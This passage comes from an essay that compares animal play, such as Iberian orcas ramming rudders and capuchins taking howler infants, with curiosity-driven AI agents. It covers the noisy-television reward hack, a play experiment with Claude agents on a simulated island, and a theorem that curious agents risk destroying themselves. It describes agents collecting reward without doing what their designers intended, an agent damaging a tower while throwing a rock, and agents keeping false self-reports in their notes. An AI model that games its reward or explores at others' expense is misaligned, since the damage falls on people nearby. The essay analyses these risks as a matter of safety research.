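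Even a positive result wouldn't show that the agent should choose its own experiments. Young animals have to create many of their own surprises, but an engineer can create them for an agent by tilting the floor or cutting a connection. The hypothesis would therefore support adding mishaps to training, and much more weakly support letting an agent improvise around people. It might also justify only small doses, since an hour a day did so much for isolated rats. The agent also has to be able to learn from what happens. A language model that stays fixed after training can do this only through notes like those the island agents kept.

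If the hypothesis is wrong for artificial agents, exploration is useful only for the information it provides for the agent's tasks. Designers could then switch it off once the agent knew enough, without making the agent less safe or capable later. An idle agent with plenty of computing time would be like Burghardt's well-fed youngster, busy but not necessarily learning anything useful. The difference between rats and mice suggests that the answer will vary with the agent's design, so a benefit measured in one agent wouldn't justify giving another the same freedom to explore.

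## Whom does play harm?

Play can harm the player, as when a fur seal pup dies because it played in the wrong pool. It can also harm others who weren't playing, while the player stays safe. In recent years, experts have linked play or boredom to two cases of this second kind, one involving killer whales and sailing boats off Spain and Portugal, and the other involving monkeys on an island off Panama.

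### Orcas and rudders

Since 2020, orcas have been ramming the rudders of boats off the Iberian Peninsula. Many rudders break, and then the crew can't steer and often needs rescuing. The orcas appear to come from a single population of about 37 animals that live on bluefin tuna.

In February 2024, whale scientists and officials met in Madrid to review killer whales' interactions with boats, at a workshop that the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee had called for. Their report, *Interactions Between Iberian Killer Whales and Vessels*, from Spain's environment ministry (MITECO), counts at least 673 interactions since May 2020. In an interaction, whales approach a boat and stay close to it for some time, whether or not they touch it. The average interaction lasted 25 minutes. Whales damaged the boat in 20 to 40 percent of the interactions that involved contact, and six boats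 sank.

The interactions have continued since then, at a somewhat lower rate. The yearly totals in orcas.pt's *Orcas Incidents* peak at 188 in 2022, fall to 112 in 2024 and rise to 128 in 2025. Adding the 2024 and 2025 totals to the workshop's figure gives roughly 900 interactions by the end of 2025, though the two sources count slightly differently. At least eight boats had sunk by late July 2026, according to Live Science's *Killer whales sink another boat off the coast of Spain*. The eighth, the Idem, sank off Spain's northern tip after orcas destroyed its rudder, and rescuers saved both people aboard.

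### Attack or game?

A long encounter with orcas feels like an attack. *Orcas and boat attacks* (Follows, 2026) describes how up to a dozen orcas rammed a skipper's catamaran. They continued even after the coastguard advised him to cut the motor and drop the sails, and were still ramming it as the sun began to set.

The workshop nevertheless agreed that the orcas weren't being aggressive, though no single observation settled the matter. Whales that ram boats don't seem to differ in their injuries from other whales, though one might expect a difference if they were taking revenge. After a rudder broke, some whales played with the pieces and left the boat. The same population has swum with small Moroccan fishing boats for decades without damaging them. Orcas elsewhere also take up useless habits and then drop them. In the summer of 1987, the habit of carrying a dead salmon on the head spread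 widely through one population in the northeast Pacific. It soon vanished, then came back briefly in 2008.

In National Geographic's *Orcas are ramming boats again and scientists now think it's a game*, the marine mammal scientist Naomi Rose says the whales' goal is to break the rudder, and they would be sinking boats if they wanted to. Eight sinkings in some 900 interactions is less than 1 percent, which is consistent with her view.

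This evidence counts against revenge as the motive of most of the whales, but it counts less against the idea that the habit began with an accident. National Geographic's *Vengeance—or playtime?* describes a scientific paper that raised the possibility that White Gladis, the only mature female then involved, had an accident with a boat and retaliated, and that the younger whales copied her. Only one whale would need to have been hurt, so comparing injuries across the population can't rule this out. Deborah Giles of the conservation group Wild Orca told Scientific American that orcas off Washington and Oregon never attacked boats, even though people had captured them and taken away their young. This is at most weak evidence against retaliation, because orca populations differ so much in their customs.

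Joana Castro and her colleagues have since published closer observations from seven occasions between 2018 and 2025 when orcas touched a research boat off southern Portugal. Ordóñez (2026), in *Ni venganza ni ataques*, reports that six of the eight whales that made contact were juveniles. The whales' behaviour ranged from curiosity to occasional signs of hostility, such as blowing bubbles and opening the mouth unusually wide. *Orcas ibéricas interagiram com barco de investigação em sete episódios desde 2018* (Green Savers, 2026) adds that some pushes were strong enough to turn or tilt the boat. The workshop's finding of "no evidence" of aggression therefore now looks a little too strong, although an open mouth is also a play signal in many other mammals. Castro's team still rejects the idea of premeditated attacks. Orcas have even presented crews with dead tuna, which makes hostility seem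 less likely.

Participants at the workshop also discussed explanations other than play and revenge. Depth sounders can sound like the clicks that toothed whales navigate by, and orcas may be treating boats as they treat large whales, whose fins they bite. Another proposal was that a change in underwater noise around the time of the pandemic lockdowns started the habit. The lockdowns are an unlikely origin because the first of Castro's contacts took place in 2018, though touching an inflatable boat is much milder than snapping a rudder.

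### Plenty of tuna

The workshop suggested that the orcas now have more spare time. Tuna were scarce between 2005 and 2011, and almost no calves survived. The whales used to chase a tuna for up to half an hour until it tired, but observers now see chases of two or three minutes. Conflicts with fishing crews have also become less common. With less to worry about, the whales, especially the juveniles, may have had time to try new things.

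One objection at the workshop was that the number of juveniles rose well before anyone reported a broken rudder. A possible answer is that young whales were already playing gently with boats around 2017 and became rougher as they grew. Castro's contact in 2018 fits that answer. But her team also saw feeding or foraging during all seven episodes, which complicates the picture of whales with nothing to do. (A research boat may tend to meet orcas where they feed.)

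A better test would check whether ramming rises and falls with the supply of tuna. Until someone does that, I would say only that abundant food may have made the habit possible. It doesn't explain why the whales chose rudders or why the reports began in 2020. Even with film, play can be hard to tell from useful behaviour. *Watch These Orcas Smash a Giant Dead Fish to Pieces* (Cara, 2026) describes orcas ramming a fish that was already dead. The researchers think this may have helped young orcas feed, or may have been play.

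### When crews fight back

Some crews have used firecrackers and flares to drive the orcas away. The workshop warned that harmful deterrents like these were failing and might reinforce the ramming and worsen the damage. An animal tends to repeat an action that has an interesting result. If a whale doesn't connect the bang with its own push on the rudder, it can't learn from the bang to leave rudders alone, and may find the boat more exciting.

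There is little evidence that deterrents made the whales ram boats more, though the fear is reasonable. The whales kept ramming boats while some crews used deterrents, so the deterrents didn't end the habit. To show that deterrents made it worse, researchers would have to compare those crews with crews who did nothing.

Interactions fell sharply in May and June 2025, mainly around Gibraltar. The Cruising Association's *Iberian Orca Interactions 2025* (2025) attributes the fall to more yachts following a shallow coastal route that the whales rarely use, although some sailors credited the noise or thought the orcas had become bored. Off Galicia, which has no such route, interactions later reached a record for October. The Olive Press (2026) reports the same shift, with encounters in the Strait of Gibraltar falling from around 90 in 2023 to 18 in 2025 while those along Spain's northern coast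 rose from 17 to 27. Keeping boats and whales apart appears to have reduced the damage without much changing the whales' interest in rudders.

Conflict with crews also puts the whales at risk. Caballero (2026) reports in *Misterio en el Estrecho* that Toñi, the oldest orca in the population, was found with pellet marks, and that early evidence pointed to a Spanish-flagged boat. If the shooter was angry about damaged rudders, the whales' play exposed them to a danger they could not have noticed while playing.

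### The capuchins of Jicarón

In 2022 Zoë Goldsborough, a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, was looking through pictures from automatic cameras on Jicarón, an island off Panama, when she saw a white-faced capuchin monkey with a baby howler monkey on his back. Nothing like it had appeared in the previous five years of footage. She and her colleagues worked out what had happened and published their study in 2025. The Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers* describes their investigation.

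Goldsborough searched tens of thousands of images and found four howler infants, nearly always with the same young male, whom she named Joker. She found no more at first, but pictures from five months later showed more infants, and by then four other young males were carrying them too. Over fifteen months the five males carried at least eleven infants, all less than four weeks old, for up to nine days at a time. The cameras recorded howler parents calling from nearby trees. At least four infants died, apparently because the males had no milk, and the researchers suspect that none survived.

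The team first considered adoption, since a pair of capuchins had once raised a baby marmoset. But animals that adopt are almost always female, and here every carrier was male. The capuchins didn't eat the infants, which counts against hunting, and they didn't play with them either. Carrying an infant brought a male no extra attention from his group. The researchers didn't see the capuchins wound the infants, according to The Washington Times (2025).

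Outright aggression looks different from what the capuchins did. *Interspecific Infanticide and Infant-Directed Aggression by Spider Monkeys* describes a young male spider monkey in Colombia that chased a howler mother, seized her infant and tore open its abdomen with a bite, all within seconds. The capuchins went about their usual business with the babies clinging to them. However, the cameras on Jicarón were on the ground, and the males probably took the infants in the trees, according to ScienceBlog's *Monkey See, Monkey Do*, so the team could say much more about how the capuchins carried infants than about how they got them.

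The order of events suggests that the other males learned the habit from Joker. At first he was nearly the only carrier. The others began months later, and the habit then spread faster and faster. It would be a remarkable coincidence if five males had each started independently after five years without a single case.

Boredom is a much more tentative explanation. Meg Crofoot, one of the project's founders, notes that Jicarón has no predators and few competitors, which leaves capuchins with "lots of time and little to do". She says only that boredom and free time "might be sufficient". The capuchins that use stone tools on Jicarón are also all male, which hints that both habits might come from the same restlessness. But no one has measured how bored these monkeys were. The island was presumably just as safe before Joker picked up his first infant, so safety alone can't explain why he started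 when he did. It also can't explain why females didn't join in.

Young primates are also strongly drawn to infants in general. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* notes that juveniles of many species touch, carry and inspect infants, and that researchers often attribute this to curiosity or social learning. Joker may have had the same ordinary interest in infants and turned to howler infants because they were available.

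Carrying infants may not count as play. It was useless to the males, they repeated it, and they were probably relaxed, so it meets some of Burghardt's criteria. But it isn't clear that they found it rewarding or varied it as animals do in play. It could be exploration that turned into a fashion. This uncertainty makes the case weaker evidence about play, but no less relevant to curiosity-driven agents, whose behaviour mostly resembles exploration.

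### Safe for the player

A relaxed field describes only the player's condition. A well-fed orca with nothing to fear is safe, but the people on the boat may not be. The workshop described orcas as careful animals that don't tend to hurt themselves, yet they have broken or nearly broken hundreds of rudders. Similarly, the infants starved while the capuchins suffered no clear harm.

The two cases show that an animal can be at ease while its play harms others, but they don't show how often this happens. In the Strait of Gibraltar, fewer than 1 percent of sailing boats have an interaction with orcas, and most animal play probably bothers nobody. If the spare-time explanations are right, though, a secure animal might be more dangerous to others because it has more time to experiment.

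Rats, degus and warty pigs restrain themselves when they play with partners, who can retaliate, leave or refuse to play again. But a yacht sailing at about six knots can't outrun an orca. Castro's boat was fast enough, and her team found that speeding away made the orcas lose interest, whereas stopping sometimes prolonged the contact. A howler monkey infant that can barely cling to its mother can't escape.

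In the earlier calculation about false play signals, honesty was the better strategy when *w*, the chance of meeting again, was greater than 1 − *b*/*c*, where *b* is the value of an honest session and *c* is the gain from a deception. A bystander doesn't play, so *b* is zero and *w* would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. The prospect of future games therefore gives an animal no reason to spare a bystander, however often the two meet. Fear of retaliation or a general reluctance to hurt others might still restrain it.

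Goldsborough guesses that the capuchins stole howler infants rather than capuchin infants because howlers were less likely to retaliate. She told Smithsonian Magazine (2025) that the team had no clear answer, but that howlers are more docile than capuchins and live in smaller groups, so stealing a capuchin infant would probably be riskier. Howlers weigh about three times as much as capuchins and could conceivably have defended their young, as The Wildlife Society's *Wild Cam* observes, so size evidently wasn't the deciding factor.

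The line between partners and bystanders doesn't simply follow species, though. Kreier notes in *Young capuchins are kidnapping baby howler monkeys* that primates quite often take infants of their own species, so an infant can be a bystander in its own group. Grueter, who reviewed how primates treat other species, told Defector that most of the abuse fell on animals such as rodents, birds and insects, not on other primates. That could be because these animals are easier to hurt safely, or because primates don't recognise their distress. Primates may also encounter them more often, so the rate of abuse per encounter would be more informative than the total.

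Orcas that live on salmon off Washington State also sometimes play with harbour porpoises until the porpoises die. The workshop's participants thought this might have begun as something milder and escalated, as the rudder-breaking may have. A playmate would have ended the game by leaving or hitting back before it went that far.

This means engineers can't simply copy the relaxed field as an exploration gate, a rule that cuts back an artificial agent's exploring when the estimated risk is high. A gate that checked only the agent's own condition, such as its battery, motors and task progress, would have let the orcas go on ramming. It would protect other people only from dangers they shared with the agent, such as a collision that would harm both.

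One remedy in the workshop report works by making harmful play less enjoyable for the player. Researchers have fitted small blunt cones to the hulls and keels of sailing boats, hoping that orcas will find the boats less attractive and stop breaking their rudders. Early results were promising, although the whales still broke several experimental rudders. Making the play less fun might be enough to protect rudders, even though it doesn't make an orca care about the crew. But someone first has to notice the harm and work out what the whale enjoys. Engineers can make an agent count harm to others more directly, because they can write its reward, but they too have to decide whose losses to include before the agent starts exploring.

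## What do curiosity-driven AI agents do when left to explore?

Engineers have been designing curiosity rewards since the early 1990s. An agent trained on one learns to seek out whatever earns the most reward, which may be an unfamiliar toy, a pile of falling blocks or a screen full of static.

### Four ways to reward curiosity

The oldest of these rewards pays an agent for being wrong. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991 for agents with a world model, a program that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The agent acts, the model makes its prediction, and the real observation arrives. The distance between the two is the reward, and the model then trains on what actually happened. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as

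r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

As the model gets better at predicting something, the reward for visiting it shrinks, and the agent moves on.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to reward novelty without predicting what happens next. The method uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the agent's reward. The second network improves with practice, so the error is lower for situations the agent has met often (*HAC Explore*, 2021). The reward therefore works as a rough measure of how often the agent has visited a situation, even when no two images are exactly alike. An agent trained with this reward beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points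 are rare. No earlier method had done so without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

A third reward, learning progress, pays for getting better at predicting:

r = error before learning − error after learning

Something the agent already predicts perfectly earns nothing, and neither does something it can never learn to predict.

Empowerment rewards an agent for having control over what happens next. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it senses later. This is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent can send to its own sensors through its choice of actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results. A robot in the middle of a room that can step in four directions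 can reach four places, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the end of a corridor, three of the four steps run into a wall and leave it where it was, so it has only two possible results, or 1 bit. An agent that maximises empowerment will leave the corridor for the open room.

### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known weakness. An agent watching a television that shows random static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps being rewarded for watching.

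Suppose an agent can press a button that always turns on a lamp, or look at a television with a single pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The agent's model first predicts 0.5 for both, then moves each prediction halfway towards what it just saw. For the lamp, which always shows 1, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, and the error halves each time. For the television, any prediction between 0 and 1 has an average error of 0.5. A prediction of 0.75, for example, is off by 0.25 when the pixel is white and by 0.75 when it is black.

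| Visit | Lamp: prediction error | Lamp: learning progress | Television: average prediction error | Television: average learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0 |

From the second visit on, an agent rewarded for prediction error earns more from the television than from the lamp, and it never has a reason to leave. An agent rewarded for learning progress earns more from the lamp, but eventually earns little from either. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

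The zeros in the last column come from testing the agent's updated model on a fresh picture. The simplest version of learning progress instead tests the model on the picture it has just learned from. Moving halfway towards that picture always halves the error on it, so the television seems to yield 0.25 of progress per visit, forever, and by the second visit it again scores higher than the lamp.

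This may help to explain a result of Bhaskara and Wang. They built a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The pattern was fixed in half the cells and random on every visit in the other half. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the fixed patterns. A model that guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

| What the agent earned reward for | Final error on the fixed half |
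|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, tested on the same pattern | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random steps) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful about the learnable half. The agent rewarded for simple learning progress did far better, but still worse than one taking random steps. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its reliance on one noisy sample at a time. Their own method, in the last row, trains a second model to estimate how unpredictable each cell will remain however much the agent learns, and subtracts that estimate from the prediction error. Random steps are unusually effective in a small grid with no walls, so the ranking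 might differ in a building. But a difference in input alone put one version of random network distillation among the best methods and the other among the worst.

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to predict only the features of an image that the agent's own actions can affect. This excludes a television across the room. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the remedy fails if the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then change the picture. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports a test with a television in a simulated maze and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agents, though some eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

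*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a similar test with a simulated car in a valley. In one version, the car had an extra action that froze it in place and replaced its observations with random numbers. The agent using Pathak's features explored 91 percent of the possible positions and speeds without that action, but only 13 percent with it. The paper's own method, which measures learning progress on new observations, fell only from 77 to 67 percent. It ranked first of seven methods with the noise and fifth without it.

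### Early agents that played with objects

Intrinsic rewards had produced something like play well before 2025. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room ten metres square with one or two simple objects, such as cones and cylinders. The agent could turn, move, and push or twist any object it could see within two metres. Its "self-model" predicted how wrong its world model would be after each possible action, and the agent favoured the actions with the largest expected error.

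At first the curiosity-driven agent mostly moved itself around, and its prediction error fell as it learned how its movements changed the view. Then the error rose again because the agent had begun to seek out objects, which are harder to predict. Eventually it had an object within reach in about 61 percent of frames, compared with 0.4 percent for an agent that moved at random. With two objects and a self-model that predicted far enough ahead, the agent brought the objects together and pushed both at once. It also learned more than the random agent and could name the shape in front of it 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.3 percent.

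An agent may not need to understand much about objects to take an interest in them. Haber and colleagues froze most of one comparison agent's visual system at random settings, which left it poor at predicting anything. It still spent 48 percent of frames near objects, because the reward drew it to whatever it predicted badly, whether or not it was learning.

Curious agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* got through more than eleven levels of Super Mario without any reward from the game, and one simulated robot did something like juggling. When curious agents played both sides of the video game Pong, they kept up long rallies, probably because a rally stayed harder to predict than the restart after a lost point. Neither agent's reward included anything about its partner, although the rallies look like the turn-taking of rats and dogs.

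Rewards for novelty also tend to favour rough handling. According to Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, novelty-seeking agents prefer throwing, flipping and poking objects, because a tiny difference in a throw leads to a very different landing. Balancing one block on another is much less surprising once it works. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added a reward for order. Their program lists the distances between each pair of objects along each direction, counts how often each distance occurs, and gives a higher reward when a few distances occur many times. A simulated robot arm with this reward built towers and regular patterns during free play, and later did better at stacking tasks. But a reward for order doesn't teach a robot to be careful with other people's things, and it might line up papers that someone had deliberately spread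 across a desk.

Comparisons with real animals have had mixed results. *Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents* reports that Plan2Explore, a leading curiosity method, was "dramatically less efficient than mice" at exploring a labyrinth. More recently, Kutscher and colleagues trained a simulated fruit fly with twenty different intrinsic rewards and compared it with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark. Some of the simulated flies never turned, or turned only one way. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning varied behaviours whose effects it can tell apart, matched the real flies best. It reproduced the differences between individual flies and the way activity in one brain region predicts a turn several seconds ahead. This makes DIAYN's goal a plausible description of how flies wander, but a similar pattern of turns doesn't show that flies pursue the same goal.

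### Thirty hours on an island

In the island experiment, Cloos and colleagues used no intrinsic reward. The thirteen agents were copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code. Each received a text description of the island, with the position, size and colour of every object, and acted through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a ring and a rock that produced new cubes when it hit something with enough force.

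A file called SOUL.md described each agent as curious and easily bored. A program started each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever the agent stopped, told it to continue "doing whatever you want to do". Each hourly restart erased the agent's conversation and left only its folder of notes. Cloos and colleagues added the restarts because agents in longer sessions became less active and fell into idle loops. Nobody told the agents what to do, but the set-up kept them from staying idle for long. Some rested anyway, answering the prompt to continue with a single full stop.

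The runs soon diverged. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another only in its thirtieth. Agent 12 never got onto a platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

Cloos and colleagues found all four of their signatures of play:

- Self-made rules: one agent placed eight cubes around a monument and set out to hop round the whole circle without touching the ground.
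- Repetition with variation: agent 12 drew a figure in twenty-five sessions in a row, checking its notes each time for a shape it had not yet made.
- Make-believe: one agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand should be.
- Activity for its own sake: the agent that had made the clock later counted fifty cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds in total, when a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. It cancelled its own record and tried again under stricter conditions.

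Another language model, Claude Opus 5, scored the play of three Claude models. It could count only actions that had a visible result on the island, to avoid crediting agents for merely talking about playing. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each signature. The scores add up over episodes, so they partly reflect how much an agent did, not just how playful each episode was.

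The curious character described in SOUL.md apparently mattered little. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of their activities. Five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the file but did far less, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. The groups were small, and the agents without the file still got the message telling them to do whatever they wanted. Still, the results suggest that much of the agents' tendency to explore came from the model. Leaving the word "curious" out of an assistant's instructions might not be enough to make it incurious.

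### What the agents learned

Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen agents four tasks, with an hour per task, and compared them with thirteen new agents that had empty notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | With no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 agents built more than two |
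| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 agents failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

The model itself had not changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. To check this, Cloos and colleagues removed specific knowledge from the notes and reran the agents five times on each task. One agent's notes described making cubes with the rock. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the agent's average fell from six five-block towers to two, the most that the island's starting cubes allow, and its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if the thrower jumps first, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed. Without that note, the agent took nineteen minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

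These edits show convincingly that the skills were stored in the notes, but not that play was a good way to acquire them, because the new agents used for comparison had no experience of the island. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that had spent thirty hours on assigned exercises.

Some of the notes were false and did harm. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them into position. It built taller towers after Cloos and colleagues deleted this note. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to waste time trying. It never got onto a platform, although jumping worked well for the others. A player in the sticker game who loses on one white block and then avoids all white blocks makes the same kind of mistake. In a shared environment, wrongly recording an action as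 harmless would be worse, because the agent might repeat it for weeks without checking again.

### The ring and the towers

The agent that lost its ring in the ocean had approached the experiment in steps, starting with a gentle throw, but the second step was too large. It had no way to get the ring back before the hourly reset. The agent then announced a "pivot to something achievable and meaningful" and built a heart of blocks in the ring's memory.

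Cloos and colleagues cite that memorial as an example of make-believe. The episode counts as good play by their four signatures, and the loss of the ring counts neither for nor against it because safety is not one of the signatures. Leaving safety out is reasonable in a study of whether machines play, and biologists' criteria for play don't mention harm to others either. But a high score for play doesn't indicate how safe an agent would be around other people's belongings.

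An agent working on an assigned task also caused damage. One of the new agents in the tower-building test discovered that it could make cubes by throwing the rock, and threw it repeatedly. The impacts knocked down a tower it had already built. It rebuilt the tower because its task was to build towers, but the task would have given it no reason to rebuild one that belonged to somebody else.

Because each agent had an island to itself, the experiment can't show whether it would have treated someone else's tower differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models to avoid causing harm, but an agent alone on an island has little opportunity to harm anyone. The nearest thing to an encounter came in early runs, when some agents accidentally came across other runs and started interacting with them. Cloos and colleagues then sealed the agents off from one another.

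### Robots that practise before they work

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models, but with an explicit rule for choosing what to play. Its system, RATs, controls a robot arm by writing programs. During play, one language model looks at the scene and suggests tasks. The system scores each task and picks the best. It then writes and runs code for that task, checks each step and tries again if something fails. It saves successful code in a library of skills.

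The score multiplies novelty by difficulty. For a task that involves one object and one skill, it is

score = 1/√(n + 1) × 4p(1 − p)

Here n is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object, and p is a cautious estimate of how often the skill works. The second factor peaks at 1 when the skill works half the time, and is zero when it always or never works. Suppose the robot has never tried to open a certain drawer, but succeeds at opening drawers 90 percent of the time. The drawer's score is 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. Suppose it has also tried three times to pick up a mug, with a skill that works half the time. The mug's score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot goes back to the mug because it scores higher.

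This resembles the claim that children seek out risks near the limit of what they can manage. It also means the robot tends to choose skills that fail about half the time. A failed grasp wastes a few seconds in a simulator but might break a mug in a kitchen.

After play, RATs succeeded on 43.8 percent of tasks in LIBERO-PRO and 38.0 percent in MolmoSpaces, two simulated benchmarks. An existing system, CaP-Agent0, succeeded on 23.2 and 21.0 percent. These gains of 20.6 and 17.0 points overstate the effect of play, because RATs also plans and checks its work more thoroughly than CaP-Agent0. Giving CaP-Agent0 the skill library was a cleaner test, and it raised the success rate by 8.9 points in a third simulator and 8.8 points on real robots.

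Unlike the island agents, RATs includes two restraints. A checker screens each program for "invalid or unsafe patterns" before it runs. Once the robot starts on tasks that people have set, Zhang and colleagues switch off the part that proposes new tasks and freeze the library, so the robot doesn't experiment during those tasks. Both restraints are separate from the score, so a task that might break something gets as many points as an equally new and difficult task that could not.

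### Are language-model agents really curious?

Amayuelas and colleagues, who object to calling such agents curious, set four conditions for using the word. An agent must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it has learned after the conversation ends. For open-ended curiosity, it must also decide for itself what to investigate.

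An agent studying a new material could think up many varied experiments, run them in any order, and add the results to its notes. Amayuelas and colleagues call this stochastic exploration. A curious agent would hold rival theories of the material, work out what each predicts, and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept the objection that a language model's predictions improve as its conversation fills with observations, but they reply that the improvement disappears with the conversation and that the agent doesn't choose its actions to produce it. Similarly, they argue that keeping notes or saved code is useful, but an agent may store a great deal without ever working out which action would teach it most. They accept that some existing systems meet the four conditions, including WorldLLM, which keeps written theories about its environment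 and seeks out observations that those theories predict badly.

They also propose tests of behaviour, and the agents in the island experiment come close to passing some of them. One test, for the condition that an agent keeps what it learns, is that its predictions should survive the loss of the conversation but not the loss of its stored notes. The memory edits showed much the same thing for skills. The agents also sometimes made predictions. One reasoned that if a block thrown during a jump gains the thrower's upward speed, a block thrown while falling should not go as high, and then found that this was true.

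The hardest condition to establish is that an agent chooses actions in order to learn. The proposed test is to check whether the agent prefers informative actions and whether that preference disappears when researchers remove whatever produces the curiosity. Removing SOUL.md changed little, which shows only that the file was not the source. Agent 12 probably learned less about the island from its twenty-fifth drawing than it would have from one more attempt at a jump, so the drawing fits play better than curiosity, at least as Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity.

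### Danger and other people

None of the four rewards or five conditions includes a term for danger or for anyone else's interests. The island agents' instructions address these only slightly more. SOUL.md tells the agent that it hates "acting blindly" and always wants to observe its surroundings, which could make it more careful, and the system prompt instructs it to work only inside its own folder. No instruction tells it to avoid breaking things or to consider whom its actions might affect. The checker in RATs is the only part of any of these systems that explicitly mentions safety.

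Some dangers to the agent can still reduce its reward. When Mario dies, he goes back to a part of the game that the agent already knows, so an agent rewarded for novelty has some reason to keep him alive. A robot rewarded for empowerment has a similar reason to avoid falling into a pit, where its actions would have few different results. But neither agent has such a reason to keep someone else out of the pit.

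People and animals can also be a source of reward. Suppose a household robot bumps into a cat. If the cat runs under the sofa every time, it is like the lamp in the earlier example. The robot makes a little learning progress from the first few bumps and then gets no more reward from bumping into the cat. If the cat bolts in a different direction each time, it is more like the television, and a robot rewarded for prediction error could keep bumping into it indefinitely.

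## Can an agent learn to stop exploring when there is risk?

Young rats stop playing when they smell a cat, but a robot rewarded for novelty has no such reaction unless an engineer builds one in. The engineer then has to decide what should trigger it and when the robot may start exploring again. Using a kind of curiosity that fades may not avoid this problem. Caron and colleagues prove that a reward for information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its surroundings, shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain about its surroundings, but the agent may do a lot of damage before then.

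### Curiosity killed the cat

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They considered an agent in a world that never resets, where the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent knows only that the world's probabilities are computable, meaning a program could calculate them.

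An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This is a modest standard. An agent that falls into a pit and can't get out meets it, because no other behaviour would earn more reward from there.

The theorem also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, which says that in the real world no course of action leads to nearly perfect reward forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually loses every recurring opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", since an advanced agent with no remaining way to destroy itself would have lost a great deal of ability. The theorem also covers harm to other people, because the event could be a flood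 in the flat below.

The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a robot is often in a kitchen but climbs the shelves there only three times. A second world could match the real one exactly until the fourth climb, after which every reward is perfect. Because the robot never makes that climb, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, it passes up perfect reward every time it enters the kitchen, and by the No Heaven assumption it is earning noticeably less. It therefore never becomes optimal there, although an asymptotically optimal agent must do so in every computable world. The same contradiction follows for any finite number of climbs, so the robot must keep climbing the shelves forever. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans by adding one action at a time.

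If each climb has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving *n* climbs is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 percent, this upper bound is 37 percent after 100 climbs and less than 1 percent after 500.

The No Heaven assumption matters because a robot that already earned perfect reward would have no reason to try anything else. But Cohen and colleagues note that their result holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, with or without the assumption. Two of the three agents they discuss explore to gain information, and the result applies to them even though they explore less often as they learn.

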